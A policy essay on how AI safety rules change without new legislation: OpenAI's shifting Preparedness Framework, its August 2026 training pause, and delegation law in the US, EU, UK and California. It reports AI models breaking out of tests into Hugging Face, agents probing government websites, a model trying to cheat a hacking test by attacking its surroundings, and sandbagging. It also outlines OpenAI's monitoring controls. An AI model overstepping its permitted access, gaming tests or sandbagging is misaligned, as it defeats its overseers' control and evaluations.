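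Such a harm can at best become a research category, which by itself has no threshold that would delay a release. OpenAI has promised to develop better measurements for these categories but has set no deadline, so a poorly understood risk may remain in one indefinitely. Sandbagging is an extreme case because a model that is good at it will make the tests for it less reliable.

The requirement is sensible, because a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it, and a company that stopped for every vague worry would never release anything. But a company can take precautions before it has a good test. OpenAI does this for sandbagging, where one option is to assume that the model is as capable as it plausibly could be. The FDA also regulated e-cigarettes before it knew how harmful they were.

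The test of speed also excludes harms that develop slowly. Emotional dependence on a chatbot would probably fail the test, however many people it affected, because it develops over months and the user can in principle recover.

### Manipulation without a threshold

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to show how it complies with California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework lists four risks, including harmful manipulation, which it defines as the "strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. OpenAI likely brought manipulation back because of the EU, since the Code requires signatories to assess it and California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it.

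| Risk | December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked, four levels | Not listed | Listed, no tiers |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked, four levels | Tracked, two thresholds | Three tiers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, four levels | Tracked, two thresholds | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, four levels | Research category | Listed, but the upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats |
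| Autonomy and loss of control | Tracked, four levels | Self-improvement tracked, other parts researched | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |

OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess it. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but not for manipulation. It thinks the best protection against influence operations is often to monitor how people use a model after release.

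This argument has some merit. The damage from an influence campaign depends on who runs it, how many people it reaches and whether they believe it, and a laboratory test cannot measure any of these. But monitoring begins only after people have access to the model. It also works best on the company's own services, so it would be little help if someone stole the model and ran it elsewhere.

Under the 2026 framework, OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The tiers give outsiders some idea of what counts as unacceptable for cyberattacks, but outsiders have no such guide for manipulation, and OpenAI could release an extremely persuasive model without exceeding any published limit. The Code calls for estimates of the possible harm from all four compulsory risks, so the EU's AI Office could reasonably ask why OpenAI estimates it for only three.

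The new document also uses California's threshold for severe harm, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is much lower than the one in the 2025 framework. A large AI-run fraud could meet California's threshold without meeting the 2025 one. However, OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and OpenAI has not added persuasion back to that framework.

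### Google DeepMind's choice and the evidence from 2026

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. This is still vague, since staff must decide which situations count and how large a change is substantial. But it gives the company a reason to keep testing for the ability and a level at which it must respond.

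*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) makes it harder to argue that persuasion is too speculative to test. It found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. OpenAI's 2023 framework had proposed a similar donation test. Its medium level was the persuasiveness of an ordinary person, so a model that performed like this would probably have exceeded it. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI would have had to judge whether it was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent".

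Another experiment gives some support to OpenAI's doubts about severity. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks their opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 21 points. People may therefore be fairly resistant to hidden political pressure from an assistant they use for other things. The result provides less evidence about fraud, or about a chatbot that someone regards as a friend.

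Neither experiment shows a model causing harm on the scale OpenAI requires for a tracked category, or a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. The evidence does not justify stopping releases over persuasion, but it supports regular tests and an agreed point at which the company would have to act. This is closer to Google DeepMind's approach than to OpenAI's. Making persuasion a research category would have been enough to start with. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, it gave up a formal place to reconsider the risk just before the evidence became much stronger.

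### The August 2026 pause

Cybersecurity had stayed on OpenAI's tracked list, and it was the first category where the framework's strictest rule became relevant. That rule, in the 2025 version, requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | After its models broke into Hugging Face, stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools, then restored them case by case |
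| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach, although the breach had made them more urgent. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing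 Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety work.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) limits the pause in Astra work to activities that did not yet meet stricter security controls, rather than halting all development. OpenAI could argue that it had specified adequate safeguards by then, so the rule no longer required it to stop. But the 2025 framework did not describe safeguards for Critical models, so outsiders had no agreed standard for judging whether they were adequate.

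### What the framework missed about training and testing

The 2025 framework mostly applied when OpenAI was about to deploy a model, either to customers or as an important agent for its own staff. OpenAI could also assess a model during training if it expected a severe risk. But for models rated High, the framework required only security controls during development, except in cybersecurity, where it also called for protection against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use. Testing a model in a closed environment did not clearly count as such use.

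OpenAI's way of measuring danger widened this gap. To learn what an attacker could get out of a model, staff test a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request and give it the best tools available. This makes the measurement more accurate, but the model may be under fewer restraints during the test than after release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it believes the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

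OpenAI's monitoring also had gaps. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published by OpenAI, says the company focused its monitoring on frontier training runs and models its staff were using, and did not monitor every run in which a model had tools. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the company already had software that could detect a model's intentions but had not applied it to the test that led to the breach, because staff underestimated the model. Researchers took about a week to notice what had happened, according to 杨 in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*.

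A critique published soon after the 2025 revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had identified part of the problem. It welcomed the new attention to misbehaving models inside the company, but objected that the framework did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and so was not "much of a commitment".

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now isolates any program a model writes from the rest of its systems, and has added barriers so that one compromised program cannot reach the internet by itself. It has extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Software checks the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and passes anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert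 concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the run.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Because OpenAI accepted this substantial expense voluntarily, the change is more credible than a promise to be careful. The expense also gives OpenAI a reason to relax the rule if competitors do not adopt similar monitoring. The framework already lets OpenAI lower its safeguards when another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, as long as OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

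The company also built a test based on the Hugging Face breach. In the test, a model faces a very hard hacking task and can try to cheat by attacking the systems around it. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about this kind of misbehaviour. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company paused training of its latest models again in September, after its agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways.

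### Whether a revised framework has appeared

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. It does not appear to have done so before it released Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls its first model at that level. OpenAI had not promised the update, but the purpose of updating first was to settle the rules before the company had a finished product waiting for release.

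On 18 August OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework, and promised to revise the framework with help from outside organisations. There was already some doubt about who would do the work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July, which the company disputes. Under the 2023 framework, that team also had to look for new risks.

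OpenAI has since published two documents on the subject. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of detailed argument from evidence that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI described these as early guidelines and said it was working on a framework to formalise them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

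These documents cover the stages that the 2025 framework largely neglected. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December, so the five tests from April 2025 still determine which risks it tracks.

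## Who answers for rules that change without a new law

OpenAI decides for itself when to revise its Preparedness Framework, and nobody outside the company can reverse the result. By contrast, a vaping company that dislikes an FDA rule can comment on the draft, read the agency's reasons and sue. People can hold a decision-maker to account only if they know who is deciding and why, can object before the decision takes effect, and can appeal to someone else who can overturn it. Legislators meet most of these conditions by voting in public and standing for election, but other decision-makers vary widely in how well they meet them.

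| Decision | Who decides | Published reasons | Chance to object first | Who can overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a use to the EU's high-risk list | European Commission | Required | Usually four weeks of public feedback | Parliament, Council, EU courts |
| Covering a new tobacco product | FDA | Required | Public comments | Courts, Congress |
| Banning a drug temporarily | DEA | Required | 30 days' notice, but only the health department has a formal say | A judge in a criminal case, Congress |
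| Changing Anthropic's safety policy | The company's board | Voluntary | None for outsiders | Only the board, most of which a separate trust elects |

### How far Congress can hand over its power

If Congress let a federal agency impose safety duties on any AI system the agency considered dangerous, AI companies could challenge the law under the nondelegation doctrine for lacking an intelligible principle. They would probably lose. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute on this ground since 1935, and it declined a good opportunity to do so in June 2025.

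That case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets how much phone companies pay into it, with help from a private company. The Fifth Circuit had objected to a "double-layered delegation", from Congress to the FCC and from the FCC to the company, according to Notice & Comment, a law journal's blog. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* summarises the ruling as finding that the company gave only non-binding advice and the FCC made every decision.

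The Supreme Court's test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* requires Congress to make clear "the general policy" an agency should pursue and "the boundaries" of its power. Congress had told the FCC to collect what was "sufficient" for the subsidies. The majority read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum, so the FCC's power to collect had a limit.

The AI law in the example has a policy but hardly any boundaries, and judges would be more likely to read some into it than to strike it down. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation wants stricter limits on delegation, and its *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research* points out that Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion read the FCC's powers fairly narrowly. A narrow reading would save the AI law but might remove the part meant for unforeseen risks.

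The nondelegation doctrine could still become stricter. Four justices signalled in 2019 that they wanted to revive it, as the Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) recounts, although only three dissented in that case in 2025. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that no precedent prevents the Court from striking down a future law.

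### When old or vague wording is not enough

The major questions doctrine poses a greater risk to a regulator that relies on an old law. West Virginia v. EPA (2022) concerned the Environmental Protection Agency's attempt to cut carbon emissions by having power companies shift from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Clean Air Act required the agency to base its limits on the "best system of emission reduction". The Supreme Court accepted that such a shift could be called a "system", but held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a question of vast economic and political significance. The Court cited the tobacco ruling of 2000 as an earlier example.

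The doctrine would not hinder the FTC from suing a company for lying about a chatbot. If the agency used its 1938 ban on unfair practices to stop a company from training a model, a court might well require clear permission from Congress. Kagan argued in her dissent in the EPA case that Congress writes broad laws because it knows it cannot foresee every problem. Her objection applies directly to AI, since a legislature can hardly give clear permission to deal with a danger it has not imagined.

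Since Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), judges have chosen the best reading of an ambiguous statute themselves, though they may still find an agency's expertise persuasive. For the previous 40 years, courts had accepted the agency's reading if it was reasonable. If a law regulated "AI models" without saying whether that included an agent built from several models, the agency's answer would no longer settle the question. Courts in different regions could disagree until the Supreme Court took a case.

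Congress can avoid much of this by expressly letting the agency define a term, as it did with the FDA's deeming power. Judges then check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly.

A carefully drafted AI law could pass all three tests. Congress would explicitly allow the agency to add new kinds of AI risk, but only for models above a certain capability and harms above a certain severity, such as a number of deaths. Courts upheld the FDA's power over new tobacco products and the DEA's emergency drug bans partly because those laws contained limits. Defining harm by severity instead of type would let the agency cover unforeseen risks, but it would exclude slow or scattered harms that are hard to count.

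These doctrines bind Congress and federal agencies. State legislatures follow their own constitutions, so a state can give an AI office powers that Congress could not.

### When the president can dismiss the regulators

For 90 years Congress could protect FTC commissioners by letting the president remove them only for a cause such as neglect of duty. President Trump removed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without relying on such a cause, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the protection was unconstitutional. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it. The majority counted making binding rules, judging cases inside an agency and suing companies as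 executive power.

The ruling covers only the FTC, but similar protections at dozens of other agencies are now doubtful. In a separate case decided the same day, the Court kept them for the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in Slaughter's case, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

Congress might want a bipartisan commission to decide which new AI risks the law covers. After this ruling, a president could dismiss any member who voted to cover a risk that the White House preferred to ignore. Defenders can reply that voters now know whom to blame. That is a real gain for large decisions, but few people will choose a president because of how an agency defined one AI risk. Companies planning products also have less reason to expect the rules to survive an election. For example, the FTC cancelled its Rytr order after a prompt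 from the White House.

Congress could still require a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts, or require a supermajority. A supermajority rule alone would do little if the president left the opposition's seats empty, as at the FTC, so Congress would need both. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could slow a commission or stop it from acting. Congress can also take its powers back, but Justice Neil Gorsuch expects that it would need a veto-proof majority, because a president is unlikely to sign away his own authority.

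### What only the EU legislature may decide

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union limits what the EU legislature can delegate. A law may let the Commission supplement or change the law's "non-essential elements", but it must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. US courts ask whether Congress gave enough guidance, but the EU legislature cannot delegate essential elements even with very detailed guidance.

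The treaty does not define "essential". The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that an element is essential if it requires political choices that belong to the legislature. The Council had adopted rules for border patrols at sea under a power to set additional surveillance measures. The rules let guards stop ships and take the people on board to another country. The Court annulled them, partly because they interfered so heavily with people's fundamental rights that the legislature had to decide. It left them in force until they were replaced.

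Banning an AI practice throughout the EU is probably this kind of choice, because it requires weighing the freedom to do business and to speak against other rights. Giving the Commission a power to add bans would therefore have been legally risky as well as politically unwelcome. Adding another hiring tool to a list that already covers hiring is much safer legally. Adding a whole new area of high-risk uses, such as companionship, is riskier than adding a hiring tool but less risky than adding a ban.

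Parliament, the Council and any member state have about two months to ask the EU courts to annul a delegated act. A company can do so only if the act affects it directly, and it may also have to show that the act singles it out. The people a rule protects can seldom bring such a case, so if the Commission removes a use from the list, there may be no one able to challenge the removal in court unless a government or Parliament takes up the case.

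### A British minister's power to rewrite a statute

No British court can strike down an Act of Parliament for delegating too much power. Parliament sometimes gives ministers a "Henry VIII power", which lets them change a statute by regulation, and in 2026 it gave them one for AI chatbots.

The Online Safety Act 2023 covers search engines and services where users share content. It does not cover a chatbot that answers only from its underlying model and does not let users share content. Yan (2026) reports in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* that Ofcom, the communications regulator, admitted it could not deal with Grok's sexual deepfakes because of how the Act applied to chatbots.

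On 2 March the government proposed to let a minister close the gap. Its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) argues that ministers could act after a consultation "rather than waiting for another suitable bill", and that the government did not yet have the evidence to write detailed duties into the law. These are reasonable grounds for some delegation, but they explain less well why the power had to cover the whole Act.

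Jonathan Hall, a barrister and the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, responded the next day in *Round 2* (2026). Members of Parliament can accept or reject regulations but cannot amend them. Hall doubted that they would have enough time or independent information to judge them, especially as Ofcom sees its job as carrying out the rules and might not comment on them. He accepted that the pace of technology may justify such powers but found the safeguards insufficient. He also wanted the bill to rule out creating new criminal offences this way.

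The House of Lords, Parliament's unelected chamber, debated the proposal on 18 March. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the Conservative Lord Davies called it "the Henry VIII power to end all Henry VIII powers" and warned that a later government could use it to remove AI rules. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, wanted a stricter "super-affirmative" procedure for major changes, which normally requires ministers to consult on a draft and consider Parliament's comments before the final vote. Lord Russell, who had served on the committee that examines regulations, said many arrive without a useful explanation or an impact assessment.

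The Lords preferred to write the rule into the statute, and voted that day to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content (RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*). Lord Davies had asked whether the engineer, the chief executive or an app store would go to prison. In April the elected House of Commons rejected the idea (Figueiredo 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*).

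The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, lets a minister amend "any provision" of the Online Safety Act to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit or assist the serious crimes listed in the Act.

| Safeguard | In the Act? |
|---|---|
| Both Houses must approve the regulations | Yes |
| The minister cannot change the definition of "harm" | Yes |
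| Foreign services fall under the rules only if they have links to the UK | Yes |
| Progress report to Parliament by 31 December 2026, unless the minister has presented draft regulations by then | Yes |
| Super-affirmative procedure | No |
| Explicit ban on creating new offences | No |
| Expiry date for the power | No |

Lord Davies's fear of a mass repeal of AI rules is probably exaggerated. The minister may repeal provisions as well as add them, but only to reduce these risks, and a British court can quash regulations that go beyond that purpose. Exempting some kinds of service would be easier, because the Act expressly allows it.

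The power is also narrower than its nickname suggests. Baroness Kidron, who led the campaign for the criminal offence, objected that the power covers only illegal content, according to Parallel Parliament. Lorna Woods, a law professor, told Yan that the government had to fit the proposal into a bill about crime, although the problems with chatbots include addiction and mental health. A minister can use the power to rewrite almost any part of the Online Safety Act, but not to protect an adult who has become dependent on a legal companion chatbot.

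The power has not yet brought change as quickly as expected. On 8 October, more than five months after it became law, the House of Commons Library's overview, *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), still listed only search and content-sharing services as covered. By contrast, the same Crime and Policing Act created offences aimed directly at tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material (Osborne Clarke, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime*, 2026). The EU's ban on such tools, which also required full legislation, has applied since 2 December.

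The government has since sought more powers in the same way. On 12 October the AI minister said the country "cannot rely solely on the companies" to manage these risks (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A week later the government added a clause on AI to a cybersecurity bill that was almost finished and left the details to regulations that would follow a consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and that Parliament would have about one day to examine it. Consultation may improve the regulations, but it comes after Parliament has given ministers the power to make them.

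### How California makes companies keep their own rules

Ministers and agencies at least act under a law that somebody else wrote. A company that publishes a safety framework writes its own promises and judges whether it has kept them, which is why Anthropic could drop its promise to pause by a board vote.

California's Senate Bill 53 takes a middle course. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to National Law Review. New York and Illinois have passed laws with similar aims, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating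 the Frontier* (2026).

A developer that breaks its own framework risks the same penalty as one that hides an incident, up to $1 million per violation. Only California's attorney general can sue under this law, so a member of the public harmed by a broken promise cannot use it (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). The penalties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine can never exceed 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model 3%. Fines for several violations would add up, and a public lawsuit might hurt a company more than the fine. As of early December 2026, eleven months after the law took effect, the attorney general does not appear to have brought a case.

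The law gives companies a reason to promise less, because a promise of "appropriate" testing is almost impossible to break, unlike a commitment to run a specific test before every release. The law requires every framework to address certain subjects, such as thresholds and the security of model weights. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and the attorney general cannot sue merely because a company's reason for lowering one was poor.

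A company can also put its legal commitments in a compliance document separate from its voluntary policy, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. The duty to justify changes probably applies only to the compliance document, so it may not cover the better-known voluntary policy that employees and journalists rely on.

The framework has to deal only with catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly, so a developer could comply fully without mentioning election manipulation.

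Even so, the duty to publish reasons is worth having. If Anthropic had dropped cyber operations from its compliance document as well as its policy, it would have had to publish an explanation within 30 days, and critics could have compared that explanation with the break-ins that became public that summer.

### Arbitrary decisions and delay that nobody answers for

The case against flexible powers is that they let a few people decide what everyone else must do, and change their minds when it suits them. An official can add a risk to punish a critic of the government or ignore one to please a donor. Companies can concentrate their lobbying on a single minister, and Yan's interviewees feared this would happen in the UK. Officials also depend on the industry for technical knowledge, so even without corruption they may come to see its interests as the public's. People may also have less respect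 for a rule made this way, which gives companies another argument for fighting it.

Legislatures are also vulnerable to capture. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. The argument therefore supports limits on powers better than it supports the claim that a legislature will always decide more fairly. But a legislature does leave a public record of who voted for what.

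The opposing argument starts from the harm that continues while nobody acts. SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI break-in (Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, considers the veto a mistake. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Unlike a veto, most inaction has no date, signature or written explanation. Ministers have to defend their bad regulations in Parliament but may never have to explain why they left a power unused.

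Courts reinforce this imbalance. US judges normally do not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, and they can order an agency to act only when a statute requires a specific step. But they can review an agency's refusal of a formal request. In 1999, environmental groups petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused, which created a decision that could be challenged in court. In Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had to base its reasons on the statute, not on its general policy preferences.

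A legal deadline can do the same. One EU law required the Commission to adopt a delegated act by December 2013 with criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the date, Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court ruled in December 2015 that the delay was unlawful. The Commission still did not adopt the criteria until September 2017, but the deadline let Sweden prove that it had failed to act. Sweden could not bring the same case over companion chatbots, because under the AI Act the Commission "may" add uses to the high-risk list but does not have to.

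Unaccountable delay is a strong reason to give officials a power to act, but it hardly justifies excusing them from explaining how they use it. Legislators can guard against both delay and unexplained action by making officials answer for refusals as well as actions. The UK's progress report is a modest example, because the minister must update Parliament by the end of December even if no regulations are ready.

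### Safeguards that leave room for speed

If a new rule were temporary, a minister or agency could act first and face a full examination later. This suits AI because there is little evidence at first and a mistaken rule would expire by itself. The time limit has to be long enough for someone to collect evidence. It works better with a duty to publish an evaluation before any renewal. Congress, for example, kept extending the temporary fentanyl ban with little new study. But even a temporary ban on an AI practice would be a political choice under EU law, so the Commission could not impose one by delegated act.

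A legislative veto takes little time if silence counts as consent, as it does with EU delegated acts. The European Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, so a divided or busy chamber lets the act through. British regulations like those on chatbots need a positive vote, so the government must find time for a debate, though members of Parliament almost never reject them. Letting Parliament propose amendments would be a better check than a second yes-or-no vote, and in urgent cases it could propose them after the rule had taken effect.

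The US Congress has less choice. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that neither House can block an agency's decision by its own vote. Since 1996, Congress has had a fast procedure for overturning a new rule, but the president must sign the measure or Congress must override a veto. Presidents rarely agree to overturn their own agencies' rules, so Congress has used the procedure mainly after a change of president. The procedure is therefore a weak safeguard against an agency that the sitting president controls.

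Publishing reasons takes the least time, because anyone who has thought about a decision already has them. The reasons should cover what the decision-maker chose, what it rejected, and the evidence behind both. An official could publish a one-page explanation on the day an emergency rule takes effect and the full evidence a month later. For AI, the main difficulty is that a company may have good grounds for keeping some of its evidence secret. An outsider who has seen everything should then be free to say whether the public reasons match the private ones, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report.

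Outside audits extend that check to facts the company has not disclosed. SB 53 asks developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but does not require an audit. A California bill called the Assure Act would place independent safety auditors in major AI companies. It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). The extension to development might cover escapes during testing, which the EU AI Act may not cover.

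An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and one who can report only privately to the board does little for the public. A regulator could instead appoint auditors from an approved list, charge the company for the work and receive every report directly. Audits that run alongside development need not slow it down. But auditors usually check a company against existing rules. For audits to help with unforeseen risks, the auditors' instructions must also cover serious dangers that no rule mentions, and the regulator must be required to respond to their findings.

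A second California proposal, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI laboratories can use for AI that improves itself, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter, and independent experts would verify the companies' monthly safety reports. Quarterly changes would be much faster than anything the European Commission can do under the AI Act. They would also give one state office great influence over a few very rich companies, so the office should explain each adjustment, and courts should be able to review it quickly.
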